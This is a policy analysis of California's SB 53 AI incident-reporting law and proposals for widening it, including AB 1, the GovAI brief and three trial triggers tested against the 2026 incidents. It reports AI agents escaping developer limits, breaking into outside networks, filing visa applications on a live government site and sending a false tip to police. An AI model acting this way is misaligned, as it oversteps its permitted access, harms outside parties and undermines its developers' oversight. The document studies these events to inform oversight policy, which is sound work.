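The effect of a federal statute on incident reporting depends largely on what it puts in place of the state laws. If Congress overrode SB 53 and created its own reporting duty, developers would have one recipient and one deadline, and the federal government might be better placed than Cal OES to act on a report about a weapon or a foreign thief. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating a reporting duty, developers would not have to report these incidents to anyone in the United States unless another law applied. SB 53's own mechanism avoids that outcome because Cal OES can designate only an existing federal rule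 that is at least roughly as strict.

Ziosi and co-authors hope that California's experience will provide evidence for federal policy, but the first annual report on incidents is not due before January 2027. A federal statute passed soon after that would have very little of this evidence to draw on. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, has endorsed the states' basic approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

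Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take over in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) predicts that this won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Any such bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The administration would probably ask for some preemption of state laws in return for his signature, since preemption is a central aim of its AI policy.

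## Should more incidents be reportable?

Victims of the AI break-ins of 2026 lost time and money, but the break-ins were also near misses that could have caused serious harm and did not. SB 53 makes a near miss reportable only if a model deceived its developer in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Some people think Cal OES should hear about many more of these events, while others expect a wider duty to produce a flood of trivial reports and make developers less candid. The Legislature will take up the question in 2027 through AB 1, a bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026 and that would make the summer's incidents reportable.

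### What near misses can teach

Disasters are rare, so most of the evidence about what goes wrong comes from near misses. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) examined how nine American industries collect that evidence, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and dams. In one hospital study they cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

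Nobody knows whether AI has a similar ratio, but the record so far is consistent with one. California's governor counted dozens of escapes and break-ins in 2026, and nobody has reported an injury from them.

Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an accident shows what failed once, while near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly. In late May 2026, six weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face, an OpenAI team noticed that agents had gained some unauthorised internet access. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests in the same month. Each event might have looked like a local mistake. If Google had noticed in time, an agency that received reports of both could have seen that agents from two laboratories were going where nobody had sent them.

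Aviation, nuclear power, energy, chemicals and construction all have near-miss reporting schemes, but these tend to be voluntary. Governments generally require reporting only for severe harm, such as deaths in hospitals or aircraft collisions. SB 53's focus on death and injury is therefore less unusual than its critics imply. However, the act doesn't invite developers to report near misses, so California lacks a voluntary scheme for lesser events.

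A voluntary scheme might not be enough, though. The best-known one, NASA's confidential aviation reporting system, has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Railroad Administration copied it, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave more like airlines than railroads. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and the industry has almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

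Requiring reports does produce them. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's main database come from medical device makers that have to file them. Experience in other industries strongly supports collecting near misses, but it doesn't settle whether California should require developers to report them.

### Companies now choose what to disclose

Developers disclosed most of the 2026 incidents voluntarily and on their own timetable. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, it waited a month to tell the Australian government and then emailed a general public inbox, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about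 Gemini's break-ins.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary of AB 1, that public accountability can't depend on companies' willingness to share information. Defenders of the current law can reply that the companies shared a lot. OpenAI published a technical report and let outside investigators in, and Anthropic published its own assessment of its incidents. But OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine, and nobody outside the companies can count the incidents they chose not to disclose.

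Victims can't make up for the missing reports, because they may not know that an AI model was responsible. Hoefer describes two such incidents at Anthropic. A model that was supposed to complete a practice version of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The recipients would have taken these for unfinished paperwork and a dishonest caller, because only Anthropic had the logs showing that a model was responsible.

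Cal OES describes the law's purpose broadly. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, it explains that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. It calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", a phrase from the act's findings. According to the same findings, reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, which could happen well before anyone is hurt.

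This is hard to reconcile with a list of reportable incidents that did not cover the largest AI incident of the year. The state replied that it never meant SB 53 to cover every such incident. That is a fair reading of the definitions, but it does little to justify them.

### The case for a short list

The governor's working group warned in 2025 that trivial reports can bury useful ones, and Wei and Heim agree that a reporting threshold can be too low. In August 2026, Cal OES was still writing its procedures for handling reports.

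OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. As a rough guide, if five developers each reported 80 such events a year, Cal OES would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week. A couple of analysts could read that many short reports but not investigate them all. How the law counts incidents may matter as much as which ones it covers. Roughly 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board before the Hugging Face attack, and if each agent's escape counted as a separate incident, that episode alone would produce 1,200 reports.

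A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. The state has already cited OpenAI's admission of 80 losses of control in its lawsuit against the company. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it doesn't stop the Attorney General from using them as evidence.

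Fear of liability seems to affect reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for use in court. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would leave less to report.

NASA's aviation scheme deals with this by removing names from reports and, with some exceptions, preventing the aviation regulator from using the reports to punish anyone. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends trying out similar protection (a safe harbour) for AI developers that report early and candidly. But this might also protect careless developers. Attorney General Rob Bonta would have a weaker case if OpenAI's 80 admissions had been privileged.

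Wei and Heim think that a single system rarely both encourages learning and holds companies accountable. California could separate the two goals by penalizing developers for concealing incidents that hurt someone and giving them legal protection for reporting incidents that didn't. This seems the most promising answer to the objection, although developers would still have to report before they knew for certain whether anyone had been hurt.

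Requiring more reports could increase security risks, because a report explaining how a model escaped could also help a thief or a hostile government break in. The more such reports Cal OES holds, the more attractive a target it becomes. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, stresses getting actionable information "to the right sets of actors", which isn't the same as sending everything to one office.

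The risk depends mostly on what the reports contain. SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement", so making more incidents reportable need not give the state many technical secrets. Developers could keep the detailed evidence themselves, and GovAI wants the law to specify which data they must preserve.

American companies already face many rules for reporting computer break-ins. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements, some of which duplicate each other, run by 22 agencies. They find that this fragmentation makes it harder to combine the data and learn from it. If a frontier model broke into a hospital's network, the hospital might already have to report the break-in to several authorities.

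But these rules mostly apply to the organisation that was broken into, which may not know that a model caused the break-in. Other cybersecurity law doesn't clearly apply to the developer either. Fischer and Presta note that the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, which is hard to show when a model acted by itself.

Collecting more incidents doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from them. Wei and Heim find that existing public databases of AI incidents often lack the information needed to improve safety, partly because companies and governments contribute little. A legal duty to report would fix the lack of contributions, but the information would still be missing if developers could meet the duty with the 40-word report that SB 53 arguably allows. A longer list of incidents without their causes might be of little use to other developers.

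Broad reporting triggers are often vague, and companies can exploit vagueness. When federal rules on vehicle defects were unclear, carmakers gave investigators confusing answers and denied that problems were related to safety. One of those carmakers later recalled vehicles for the same problem.

But a narrow rule can create loopholes. Some states' data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Where states closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. SB 53's clause on stolen weights has a similar weakness, because a theft isn't reportable until someone is hurt.

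### What else would have to change?

Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The dispute in California is mainly about the fourth, how close an event must come to causing harm, but that choice affects most of the others.

| Choice | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Mainly learning, with penalties for not reporting |
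| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, other outsiders or governments | Frontier developers must report to Cal OES, and the public may |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Harm, plus some deception of the developer |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for frontier developers, voluntary for others |
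| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Optional sharing and an anonymised annual report |

In Wei and Heim's scheme, a flaw in a test environment's containment is a hazard. The hazard becomes a situation when somebody runs a capable agent in that environment. If the agent escapes and reaches a hospital's network but no patients are harmed, that is a near miss. A rule covering every hazard would require developers to report every unfixed bug, and none of the Californian proposals appears to go that far.

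Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want to widen the second choice instead, with independent reporting that also covers openly available models and the agents built from them. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Even with a wider list of incidents, SB 53 would probably not require anyone to report a real attack by that worm if the models behind it were below the compute threshold.

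### The proposals of 2026

The Next Web reported that OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, called in August for California to strengthen it. This weakens the argument that a wider reporting duty would be too burdensome for developers. It is weaker evidence about small frontier developers, which have to meet the same reporting duty with far fewer staff.

In September, Governor Newsom issued an executive order telling state agencies to draft new AI safety rules and reviving the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order also convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI laws, and sped up two new laws on independent AI auditors and verifiers. The order did not change what triggers an incident report, when it is due or what it must contain, because a governor can't amend a statute by executive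 order.

GovAI published its brief the same month, with seven recommendations for American states and the EU:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its source
- specify what data developers must preserve
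- test a safe harbour for early and candid reports
- require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry

The first would change California's reporting trigger most. The second would matter mainly for models still in training and for deception during tests designed to elicit it, because SB 53 already covers incidents during internal use and testing if they meet the definition. The last would help address the lack of information about causes in reports.

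At a hearing in October, California legislators questioned AI executives and experts and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). The deadline for passing bills that year had passed on 31 August, so the legislators could only indicate what they wanted from the next session.

Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance in October with a definition that California could use. Hoefer reports that it defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without being told to, and that undermines its operator's limits or oversight. The definition covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those caused mainly by an attacker manipulating the agent. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of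 a control incident. The guidance also recommends much fuller records than SB 53 requires, including tamper-resistant logs and a root cause analysis.

On 10 November, Ziosi and co-authors wrote in a Carnegie Endowment report that California will need to ensure the government receives "sufficient information on serious incidents". They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws by trusting companies to manage risks and letting the state verify what they say. That supports requiring reports of more incidents than the current list covers, but "serious incidents" is narrower than GovAI's category of near misses. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's 2025 working group, has since joined Anthropic.

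The state's Government Operations Agency released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November, after consulting Cal OES and the governor's experts. It recommends that California expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards and require independent testing. The governor's published list of recommendations doesn't specify a new trigger, deadline or form for incident reports. The agency also wants the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown of AI systems that officials consider dangerous. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) led with that proposal. The shutdown power would be of little use without early reports, because officials need to know that a model is misbehaving before they can shut it down.

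**AB 1 is the most specific proposal.** It would amend SB 53 as follows, according to Bauer-Kahan's summary:

| | SB 53 now | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | Four kinds, three of which require harm | Also covers loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Who counts as a large developer | Revenue above $500 million a year, with affiliates | Spending above $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
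| State's power to follow up | None in the reporting section | Emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it |

The bill's shorter deadline would make first reports less reliable. Trade groups said in 2025 that even 15 days might be too short to establish the facts, and one hour is enough time to phone the police but not to investigate. A 24-hour deadline is workable if the first report can be brief and the developer corrects it later. Wei and Heim consider this approach suitable for severe AI incidents. SB 53 makes corrections optional, so a drafter who shortens the deadline should probably make them compulsory.

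The new test for large developers could affect Company B, the invented firm with $30 million in revenue and one frontier model. Training that model might cost about $140 million in computing alone. If Company B spent that in one year, it would count as large under AB 1. It would then face the $1 million penalty for not reporting, if the penalty clause still covers only large developers. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would extend California's AI rules to more companies.

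Other bills could affect reporting less directly. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would require frontier developers to publish monthly reports, even if nothing had gone wrong, on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and other work. Independent evaluators would check the reports. The Attorney General supports Becker's bill and another that would add reporting requirements to SB 53.

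Another proposal would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). If the Legislature passed both this and a duty to report escapes, prosecutors could use a developer's own report as evidence against it, which would make the objection about candour much stronger.

The Legislature begins its main work on 4 January 2027. Focal News reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supports new AI measures, but not necessarily this one. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless legislators passed it as an urgent measure by a two-thirds vote.

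### Three possible triggers, tested on the 2026 incidents

Suppose the Legislature added one of three events to SB 53's list. A developer would have to report if a frontier model:

- gained unauthorised access to a computer system outside the company
- escaped the limits that its developer had set on where it could act
- contributed to more than $1 million in damage

The wordings and the damage figure are illustrations, not the text of AB 1. The table assumes each incident involved a frontier model, although Anthropic said one of its models was not one.

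| Incident | Outside access | Escape | $1 million in damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| OpenAI agents take over part of the company's own research network | No | Yes | Uncertain |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Australian Medicare portal | Yes | Probably | No published sign of it |
| Claude models enter three organisations through an internet connection left open by mistake | Yes | Arguable | No published sign of it |
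| Gemini hacks three companies during a contractor's tests | Yes | Arguable | No published sign of it |
| Anthropic model files visa applications on a live government site | Probably not | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to the police | Probably not | Probably | Very unlikely |

**Outside access** would cover the best-known incidents. It would miss the visa applications and the police tip, because anyone may fill in a public form. It would also miss everything agents did inside OpenAI's own network.

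This trigger would also sometimes come late. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. Even with a 24-hour deadline, its report would have been due on 21 July, the day the company told the public. A report would have been more useful to the state in the Gemini case, which the public didn't learn about for nearly two months.

As worded, the trigger would also cover ordinary crime. If a criminal used a frontier model to break into a shop's email account, the developer would have to report the break-in once it found out. A drafter could avoid this by limiting the trigger to actions that no user had requested.

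Requiring companies to report **escape** would have given the earliest warning. OpenAI noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, so a 24-hour rule could have produced a report about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This requirement would also produce the most reports, possibly including all 80 of OpenAI's losses of control.

The federal definition of a control incident would cover the visa applications fairly clearly. The trigger is weakest where a human failed to set a limit, as in Anthropic's three break-ins, because it is less clear whether Claude compromised a limit that its developer had not put in place. The definition also requires the agent's actions to be "significant", and companies would argue about that word much as they can now argue about "materially".

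**A damage threshold** would probably have missed most of the 2026 incidents. Hugging Face's costs might have exceeded $1 million, but the developer has the duty to report, and it is the victim that knows what a break-in cost. The total may also take months to settle. A $100 million threshold would almost certainly have caught none of these incidents.

Damage is still the only one of the three that covers harm without a break-in or an escape. Wei and Heim mention an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code, and an AI-assisted scam that took $25.6 million. An agent that deletes files using a password its owner gave it has neither entered a system without permission nor left the one it was supposed to work in.

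A rule that covered both outside access and escape would include every incident in the table. It could also limit the number of reports if developers filed one for each connected series of events, however many agents took part. A damage threshold could then cover expensive accidents that the rule missed.

None of these triggers would help with an incident that the developer hasn't noticed. Anthropic's model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. A 24-hour deadline would have cut days from the delay after detection but wouldn't have shortened the two months before it. Anthropic found its three break-ins only when it reviewed its test logs after OpenAI's disclosure. Requiring developers to search such logs regularly might therefore reveal more incidents than a shorter deadline would.
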